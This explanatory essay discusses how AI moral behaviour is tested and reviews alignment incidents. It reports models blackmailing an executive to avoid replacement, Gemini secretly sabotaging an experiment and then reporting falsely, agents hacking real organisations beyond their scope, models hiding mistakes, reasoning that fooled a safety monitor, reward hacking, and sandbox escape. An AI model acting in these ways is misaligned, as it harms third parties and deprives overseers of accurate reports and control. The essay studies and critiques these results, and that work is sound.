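*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on trolley cases like those the Moral Machine put to people. The models' choices broadly matched people's preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more rigid than people's choices.

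Some researchers want to use dilemmas as a benchmark, a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that this is a mistake. Foot and Thomson used dilemmas to explain people's intuitions rather than to grade them. A benchmark for recognising images works because each picture has a correct label, but a moral dilemma is designed to have no right answer. Scoring a model against the Moral Machine results therefore measures how well it agrees with the people who played.

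The choice of scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Suppose 60% of people would swerve in some case and 40% would brake. A model that always swerves agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that swerves in 60% of its answers matches the split in public opinion exactly, but agrees with a randomly chosen person only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The first model scores higher on agreement with individuals and the second on matching the overall split, but neither score shows which model is more ethical.

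Someone who doubts that moral facts exist might reply that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that survey data can measure social acceptability, but he objects that researchers often present the results as a measure of ethics. He worries that a company could then call its car "ethical" because it scored well on trolley cases.

His argument is convincing about verdicts on single cases, but it doesn't rule out every test that uses a dilemma. German law forbids self-driving cars from weighing people by age. A tester could therefore give a model the same crash twice, changing only a pedestrian's age, and fail the model if its choice changed, whichever person it spared. The tester wouldn't need a survey to find the right answer, because the law sets the standard.

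A more practical problem is that a model's answers to moral questions may not reliably predict what it does. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had previously called the practice unethical. A questionnaire would not have revealed this, which is a good reason to observe models while they carry out tasks.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

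The most famous staged scenario comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study of 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave each model a job at a fictional company and access to company emails. In the best-known version, the emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Some versions also gave the company a new goal that conflicted with the model's own.

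In one test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an affair. According to The Jerusalem Post, it resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of tests, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between goals. Models from other companies behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions.

The researchers acknowledged that the setup was artificial. They had limited the options so that a model had to either fail at its goal or do harm, whereas a real workplace would usually offer other choices. They had also put the important facts close together, so a model might have treated the affair as a clue it was meant to use. They knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

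The scenario is contrived, but unlike in a trolley case, the model could have avoided hurting anyone by accepting its replacement. People therefore broadly agree on what it should have done, so LaCroix's objection to dilemmas doesn't apply. In this respect, the test is like checking whether a car stops for a pedestrian.

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's later view that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave this way. If it is right about the cause, the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. A model with access to real emails could still do damage that way, but the 96% rate probably depended a good deal on how closely the scenario resembled such stories.

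### What a stress test can show

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, and compare it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In their view, the ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They urge AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes. An alarming message from a model is also an anecdote until researchers show how often such messages occur and how the model's behaviour changes when the threat of replacement is removed.

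Defenders of staged scenarios can reply that a stress test is meant to be extreme. Engineers crash cars into walls to see whether the seat belts hold, even though few drivers hit walls head-on. This is a fair answer to the charge that the scenarios are unrealistic, but not to the charge about anecdotes, because a transcript has to be interpreted and lacks the agreed measurement of a crash test.

A stress test is also not enough to set priorities. If models carry out N tasks, a fraction s of which resemble the staged scenario, and misbehave in a fraction r of those, the expected number of incidents is N × s × r. With a billion tasks and r = 0.96, there would be 960 incidents if one task in a million resembled the scenario, but only about one incident if one task in a billion did. The experiment estimates r, and only for situations very like the one the researchers built. It does not estimate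 s, and surveys about trolley cases did not measure how often those cases occur either.

### Sabotage and fraud in the 2026 scenarios

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the blackmail study with scenarios closer to everyday office work. An AI system simulated the other people and the computer tools. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model, and another model sorted the transcripts by outcome.

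In one scenario, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company. The project's leaders had decided to run an experiment despite the agent's objections about the welfare of the AI system they were changing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In the run the researchers describe most fully, it disabled the experiment, reported that everything had gone normally, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions.

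Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. But nine of them, including Kimi, interfered openly in 5 to 13 of their runs, for instance by pausing the experiment without permission and telling the team. Whether this counts as misconduct is more debatable, since some people would admire an employee who did the same.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate of secret sabotage runs from about 34% to 74%, and a model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The scenario also supplied the history of objections, which the model found in old messages, so Gemini was to some extent acting out a role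 the researchers had written.

The fraud scenario is less dramatic and probably more useful. A fictional founder who was closing his start-up asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for help with paperwork. In one run, it sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, drafted a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and then removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It finally refused when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to show approval for the payment. In another run, it recognised the problem at once and refused to send the figure, and in a third, it warned the investors without telling the founder.

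The first run may have been an ordinary failure to put the evidence together, or GPT-5.5 may have noticed the fraud and helped anyway. Lynch and colleagues point out that the two cases need different safeguards. The scenario therefore doesn't fit neatly into either category, dramatic conflict or competence failure. Whether such variation is evidence of a wrong goal or of erratic error is a separate question.

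### Models that suspect a test

Staged tests are a poor guide to real conduct if models act differently in scenarios they classify as tests. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. If that classification caused the difference, tests that a model classifies as tests will make it look safer than it is.

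Later results are less clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, far more often than any model from outside Google. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%), but with so few runs the difference means very little.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within the rules, and found that Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into another organisation's system, in 82% of runs. In all of the harmful runs, it had stated that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. They were fake, so some of the 82% may reflect a correct guess that the exercise was harmless. The same suspicion might therefore make a model behave well in a test of honesty and badly in a test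 of hacking. It is hard to correct a result for suspicion without knowing whether the suspicion improved or worsened the model's behaviour.

### Four break-ins during security tests

In some of the 2026 incidents, a model treated real surroundings as fake. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. It had found the cases by searching 141,006 test runs. In September it added a fourth case, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

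All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve hidden information from a practice network. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking because the tests were meant to measure hacking ability. The prompts also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

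The table separates what else went wrong in the set-up from what each model did.

| Model | Further problem in the set-up | The model's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | None reported | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | The practice target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an outside organisation's system, then stopped after recognising a real company |
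| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Downloaded and altered the real company's user records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for abandoning the task did not work | Entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information |

Anthropic now attributes the models' conduct to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead takes roughly the view that the set-up was to blame for all of it, on the grounds that the models had received false information and believed it. Anthropic had itself called the first three cases closer to operational failures in July, but by September it had decided that it had relied too heavily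 on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

### Whether the models had good reason to think it was a game

The best evidence for biased reasoning is Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 with fresh copies of itself. Anthropic showed the copies each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the items probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps. It could evidently read the evidence correctly, so this was not an ordinary failure of perception.

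Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with small changes. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the situation was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan completely, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of replays.

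In one replay, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2%. The earlier rule for when a car should brake implies that a model should stop at 5% if attacking a real organisation is more than 19 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise, and at 1% if it is more than 99 times as bad. Abandoning an exercise does almost no harm, so Mythos 5 should probably have stopped even if its low estimate had been justified. Its calibration looks poor, but better calibration alone would not have been enough, because the model also gave too little weight to the possible harm.

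Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays, it took some action against the company about 69% of the time, and further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The prompts lacked a clear statement of which systems were off limits, and including one might well have prevented this incident.

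The research model behaved best, though luck may have helped. When Anthropic replayed the point at which it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance. If the chances were not independent, it might never have stopped. But when Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of finding that its target was down. This fix took little effort and required no advance in moral reasoning.

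These findings are limited because Anthropic relied heavily on its own models to classify the transcripts, and replays cannot fully reproduce the original conditions. The company has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosure was partly marketing, since a break-in advertises how capable a model is. That suspicion is reasonable for the July announcement but fits the September findings less well, because they implicate the company's training as well as a contractor's test.

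### Incidents without a faulty connection

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, which supports treating those incidents as ordinary engineering failures. That explanation doesn't fit the hacking test of Mythos 5 run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, because the institute had left the internet on deliberately, as was then its normal practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard, which should help with testing but can't help with an agent whose job is to use the internet.

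These figures also show how much an incident rate depends on which runs it includes. The four earlier incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts that Anthropic searched. The British rate was about one in five. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they provide little evidence of what a model does when it has the opportunity. The British test used a single model with its safeguards off, so its rate can't be applied to ordinary use either.

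Some milder cases did not involve hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers conduct on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic found minimal impact and considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins. Submitting the form could be a simple misjudgement, but working around a restriction is closer to the recklessness in the hacking tests.

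OpenAI began publishing its own cases in September 2026, when it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The reports include cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). Making up data is a familiar reliability problem. Hiding a mistake is worse because it deprives the people in charge of the chance to correct it, much as Gemini's false report did in the staged experiment.

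Four more cases followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Whatever the models did, that delay was a failure of human supervision or organisation, like Uber's failure to check recordings of its test drivers.

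Automated supervision can fail as well. Anthropic tested whether one of its language-model monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

### Whether the incidents resemble the staged scenarios

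The four break-ins resemble both ordinary failures and staged conflicts. The open connection, the broken command and the vague instructions are faults a crash investigator would list. But in each case a model had an opportunity to do harm and took it when it could have stopped. This is an important difference from the car crashes, none of which involved a choice between victims. Staged scenarios have turned out to resemble real incidents more closely than trolley cases do.

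The Anthropic incidents do not closely resemble the blackmail scenario. Nobody was threatening to replace the models, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic give similar accounts of what went wrong when their agents acted against instructions. In each Anthropic incident, the model could not complete its task as intended and kept trying. A test scenario with a broken tool and a deadline would have been better preparation for these incidents than the blackmail scenario.

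Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These rates call for caution because the system running the test tries to provoke bad behaviour. Still, staging a scenario after a real incident seems sensible, much as Volvo and Thatcham did when they re-created the Tempe crash.

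Testing models outside the setting of the original incident is also worthwhile. In staged tasks from ordinary software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in about 60% of runs, while Opus 5 did so in 15% and Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic suspects that the main cause is reward hacking, or scoring well on a training task in a way its designers did not intend. A model rewarded for breaking rules in badly built training tasks may go on breaking them elsewhere. To test this, Anthropic simulated a simplified version of an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained towards reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. If the suspicion is right, fixing faulty training tasks, a fairly mundane engineering job, would help prevent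 some of the most alarming behaviour.

Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5 comes closest to showing what displaced safety work. The company trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic worried that the exercises made models lazy. It released that version and now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. A version it later trained with a wider range of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic put usability ahead of the safety work, much as Uber delayed emergency stops because it was concerned about needless braking. Nothing in the account suggests that interest in blackmail scenarios influenced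 the decision.

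## Whether AI systems fail through wrong goals or through erratic error

In the staged fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder in one run, refused in another and warned the investors in a third. These responses don't seem to come from a stable goal. If AI systems mostly do harm in this erratic way, the claim that competence failures cause most of the preventable harm applies to AI much as it does to cars. If they mostly do harm by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, the dramatic scenarios represent the danger better.

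In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much AI failure comes from wrong goals and how much from erratic error. As part of a research programme at Anthropic, they gave models each task at least 30 times and compared the results.

### Bias, variance and error incoherence

A clock that is always ten minutes fast makes the same mistake every day. A clock that is ten minutes fast on half of all days and ten minutes slow on the rest is wrong by just as much, but its average reading is right. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error bias and the scattered part variance. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then

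error = bias² + variance.

Both clocks have an error of 100. The fast clock's error is all squared bias, and the unsteady clock's is all variance.

Hägele and colleagues define error incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the fast clock and 1 for the unsteady one. They interpret bias as consistently pursuing a wrong objective and variance as something more like an accident.

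Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance (erratic error) rather than bias (systematic error), so it can rise even as total error falls. If a new version of a model cuts squared bias from 0.04 to 0.01 and variance from 0.01 to 0.005, total error drops from 0.05 to 0.015, but incoherence rises from 20% (0.01 / 0.05) to 33% (0.005 / 0.015).

On a single pass/fail test, error incoherence equals the model's success rate. If the model passes on a fraction p of its runs, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so dividing the variance by the error leaves p. Over many tests, incoherence is the average success rate weighted by how often the model fails each test, so a high figure means that the model mostly fails at things it can sometimes do. An agent that always passes the same five tests out of ten and always fails the rest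 has an incoherence of 0%, while one that passes each of the ten half the time fails equally often but has an incoherence of 50%.

### What the experiments found

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. All are reasoning models, which write out their working before answering.

| Setting | What the models did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answered hard multiple-choice science questions | Errors were more erratic where reasoning was longer |
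| MMLU | Answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge | Larger models' errors were less erratic on easy questions, but not on the hardest |
| SWE-bench | Repaired real software, which unit tests then checked | Errors were more erratic where the agent took more actions |
| Model-Written Evals | Answered questions about matters such as self-preservation | Errors were generally more erratic where reasoning was longer |
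| Imitating an optimiser | Predicted each step towards the lowest point of a curve | Larger models reduced bias faster than variance |

The clearest result is that models were consistently more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose that example because it was among the most variable, but it is still a good reason not to read much into a single alarming answer about shutdown.

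Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions is noisy.

In the optimiser experiment, the researchers trained their own models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. As the models grew, their average endpoint approached the target faster than the spread of their endpoints shrank. If powerful AI systems developed in the same way, they would be more likely to pursue the right goal unreliably than to pursue a wrong one competently. But the training data contained only the right goal, so the models had little opportunity to learn another.

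The paper also includes an older survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Eleven raters are very few, and coherence in the survey mostly meant how well a single set of goals explained an entity's behaviour, which is different from giving the same answer twice. For example, a company with many competing aims could still handle every customer's complaint the same way.

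Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Goals still matter in their view, and they think researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly specified training goals, because a capable model could pursue those quite consistently.

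### Objections to the measure

Much of the criticism concerns the word "incoherence". The word suggests a system that rambles or works against itself, but the measure only compares separate attempts at the same task. A broken program that answers "B" to every question scores 0% on incoherence, while a program with almost no error (a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001) scores 99.9%. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error incoherence", which reduces the confusion.

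A more serious objection is that consistent error need not come from a goal. A model that picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question thirty times probably has a misconception. In the optimiser experiment, the smallest models had high bias because they lacked the capacity to follow the path, not because they had a different goal. Bias can therefore reflect lack of ability as well as wrong aims, so a fall in bias doesn't show that a model's aims have improved. The paper bases its conclusion about goals mostly on exam questions and code, where lack of ability probably explains most of the errors.

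Question difficulty might explain the finding on length, since models reason longer about harder questions and their answers to those questions may also scatter more. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, which differences in difficulty between questions can't explain.

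The correlation between longer reasoning and incoherence doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model erratic. A long argument may make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model produces it. Or a model that has already lost its way may simply go on for longer. When the researchers used the providers' settings to let models reason more, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length caused incoherence, it should have risen. Long reasoning looks more like a symptom of incoherence than a cause, though it would still be a useful warning sign.

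Averaging several attempts helped more. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as expected from theory, and bias stayed the same. In the earlier example, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.005 to 0.00125 and incoherence from 33% to 11%. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent can't average irreversible actions such as deleting a file.

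Variance also groups together failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it received thousands of words earlier, or it may never look up a fact it needs. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should fix the first problem but would not supply the missing fact. Researchers could tell these causes apart by rerunning failed attempts with one change at a time, much as Anthropic did with its break-ins. Nobody seems to have done this with the *Hot Mess* data.

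### How consistently newer agents repeat a task

Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025 on models released earlier that year, and nobody seems to have repeated it directly with newer ones. The closest later work is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. τ-bench simulates customer service, and GAIA sets general tasks that require web browsing and work with files. They scored consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if exactly half succeed.

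Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. This fits the idea that scale alone won't remove erratic error. The results on difficulty fit less well, because as GAIA's tasks got harder, consistency fell steadily in some models and rose steadily in others.

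Consistency means little without accuracy, as the scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* show. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents, presumably because it failed so consistently. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87. Even a score of 0.87 implies that between 14% and 20% of tasks ended differently on at least one of the five runs.

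Other tests from 2026 found similar variation:

- In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Sonnet agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 every time.
- In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development, 11.5% of 980 coding tasks flipped between pass and fail across two equivalent runs. The researchers had set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. Variation can remain even then, for reasons as mundane as how busy the server is.
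- On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three.

Doubao's result shows that agents can also fail consistently. The Sonnet agent passed 19.3% of its individual runs, which implies that about 90% of its failed runs came from the 63 tasks it never passed.

*ORAgentBench* (2026) sets planning and optimisation problems, and its results can be compared by level of difficulty. An agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each task three times. The last column applies the pass/fail formula to the results, and it gives ranges because the published totals don't separate tasks solved once from tasks solved twice.

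| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved at least once | Solved every time | Never solved | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 18 | 7 | 14 | 11–14% |
| Medium | 41 | 18 | 6 | 23 | 9–10% |
| Hard | 34 | 11 | 1 | 23 | 7–8% |

The agent's successes became less repeatable as the tasks got harder, but its failures became more consistent, because it never solved most of the hard tasks. The trend in failures is the opposite of what the *Hot Mess* results would suggest, but it doesn't refute them, since three runs are few and pass/fail scoring counts an agent that fails in three different ways as consistent. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) proposes that variation peaks at the edge of an agent's ability and falls sharply on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. This could reconcile the results, because making a task harder could then make errors more or less erratic, depending on how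 hard it already was for the agent.

### Why models guess with confidence

An unreliable agent would be less dangerous if it could warn people when it was likely to be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both main stages of training. A model first learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. The number of facts that appear exactly once helps estimate how many never appear. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share that appear once. If 20% of birthdays appear once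 in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would imitate the text poorly.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, including GPQA and SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know".

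Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that was 80% sure would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain.

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

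Some newer tests do penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* uses a scale from −100 to 100, on which 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones and abstaining doesn't change the score. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 and gets 68% of the questions right. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scale suggests, Fable 5.1 answers 22% wrongly and abstains on 10%, so it still gives a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right.

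Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent agents. But on the GAIA benchmark, the agents had not become noticeably better at telling tasks they had completed correctly from tasks they had failed. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check.

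The birthday example also complicates the split between erratic error and wrong goals. The dates varied, so by Hägele and colleagues' measure much of the error is variance. But the model consistently guessed when it should have abstained. If Kalai and colleagues are right, it did so because developers had rewarded guessing. In that case, the error is both a competence failure and the result of a badly specified training goal, and the fix is to change the reward.

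### Why a small share of consistent error can still be dangerous

Even if most errors are erratic, the erratic ones may not cause most of the harm. Suppose a company's agents make 900 erratic errors costing $1,000 each and 100 consistent errors costing $100,000 each. Erratic errors are 90% of the total but cause only $900,000 of the $10.9 million in damage. Erratic errors could easily be the more expensive kind instead, and counting wrong answers on a benchmark doesn't show which case is more realistic.

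Consistent errors are also harder to catch. If three copies of a model err independently on 10% of cases, a majority vote is wrong on at most

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of them. If all three copies make the same mistake on the same 10%, the vote is wrong on 10%, and there is no disagreement to alert anyone. A company that uses one copy of a model to check another has the same problem.

Small consistent errors can also build up faster than random ones. Hägele and colleagues correctly point out that variance usually accumulates over a long task unless something corrects it, but a steady drift accumulates too. Suppose each step adds independent random error with a variance of 0.01 and a drift of 0.01 in one direction. After n steps the variance is 0.01n and the squared bias is (0.01n)², so the squared bias is larger after more than 100 steps, and the gap keeps growing.

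| Steps | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

If a model's errors drifted gradually in one direction over a long task, tests on short tasks would show almost nothing but noise. Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with task length, which is some evidence against such a drift in the models they tested. But they also believe that none of their tasks had a seriously misspecified goal. They worry that where developers do specify a goal badly, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve and other kinds of error shrink.

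An AI system can pursue a goal within a run even if its behavior varies between runs. In the staged research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. If the other nine count as passes, its error incoherence is 45%. But secret sabotage is purposeful, even if it happens only about half the time. The 45% figure also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemini interfered, openly or secretly, in 19 of the 20 runs, so if any interference counts, incoherence drops to 5%.

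Erratic errors can still do harm. An agent with a 1% chance of wiping a database on each run has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent runs. But people can discover this kind of fault by running the agent many times on ordinary work. If a model misbehaved consistently, but only when nobody was monitoring it, the misbehavior would not show up in the bias measured by a test that never recreated those conditions, however many times researchers ran the test.

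## How to set priorities when the harms are unlike

Poor pedestrian detection and crash dilemmas both lead to road deaths and injuries, so they can be compared in the same units. Alignment researchers face a harder comparison between small, frequent harms, such as an agent botching an expense claim, and the enormous harm a system might do if it escaped human control, which has never happened and may never happen.

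### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Some charitable funders compare unlike problems by asking three questions, which Effective Altruism Concepts' *importance neglectedness tractability* puts in plain words. Importance is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem, tractability is how solvable it is, and neglectedness is how little work it already gets. According to the reference entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the test around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. In late 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a version in which the three factors multiply to give the good done per extra person or dollar. One way to write it is

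good done per extra dollar = I × T × (1 / R).

I is the harm that a complete solution would prevent. R is current spending, so 1 / R measures neglectedness. T is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in spending would solve. The formula gives more weight to neglected problems because an extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that gets $10 million but only a 0.1% increase for one that gets $1 billion.

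Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose AI errors in hospitals will kill 500 people a year, or 5,000 over the next decade, and the world is spending $500 million to prevent them. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of killing 10 million people in that decade, or 10,000 expected deaths, and the world is spending $100 million to prevent it. T is 0.1 for both problems.

| Problem | Expected deaths | Current spending | Deaths prevented by an extra $1 million |
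|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital errors | 5,000 | $500 million | 1 |
| Catastrophe, 0.1% chance | 10,000 | $100 million | 10 |
| Catastrophe, 0.001% chance | 100 | $100 million | 0.1 |
| Catastrophe, 0.1% chance, more existing spending | 10,000 | $2 billion | 0.5 |

With the original numbers, the extra $1 million does ten times as much good preventing the catastrophe as it does in hospitals. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the money does ten times as much good in hospitals, and at 0.01% the two are tied. Hospitals also come out ahead if the chance stays at 0.1% but other funders have already put $2 billion into preventing the catastrophe. Hospital records could show whether errors were killing 500 people a year or 5,000, but no record could show whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% or 0.001%. Two careful people using the same formula could therefore choose to fund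 different problems.

*Against neglectedness* argues that people who use the test give neglectedness too much weight. That seems right for problems that need a large sum before anyone makes progress. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 researchers to rate areas of technical safety work. The respondents considered eight areas, including protecting a model's files from theft, highly important but doubted that an extra $10 million over two years would achieve much in them. A small grant to such an area might achieve almost nothing, even though the formula would rank the area highly if T were set too optimistically.

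### The case for ordinary failures

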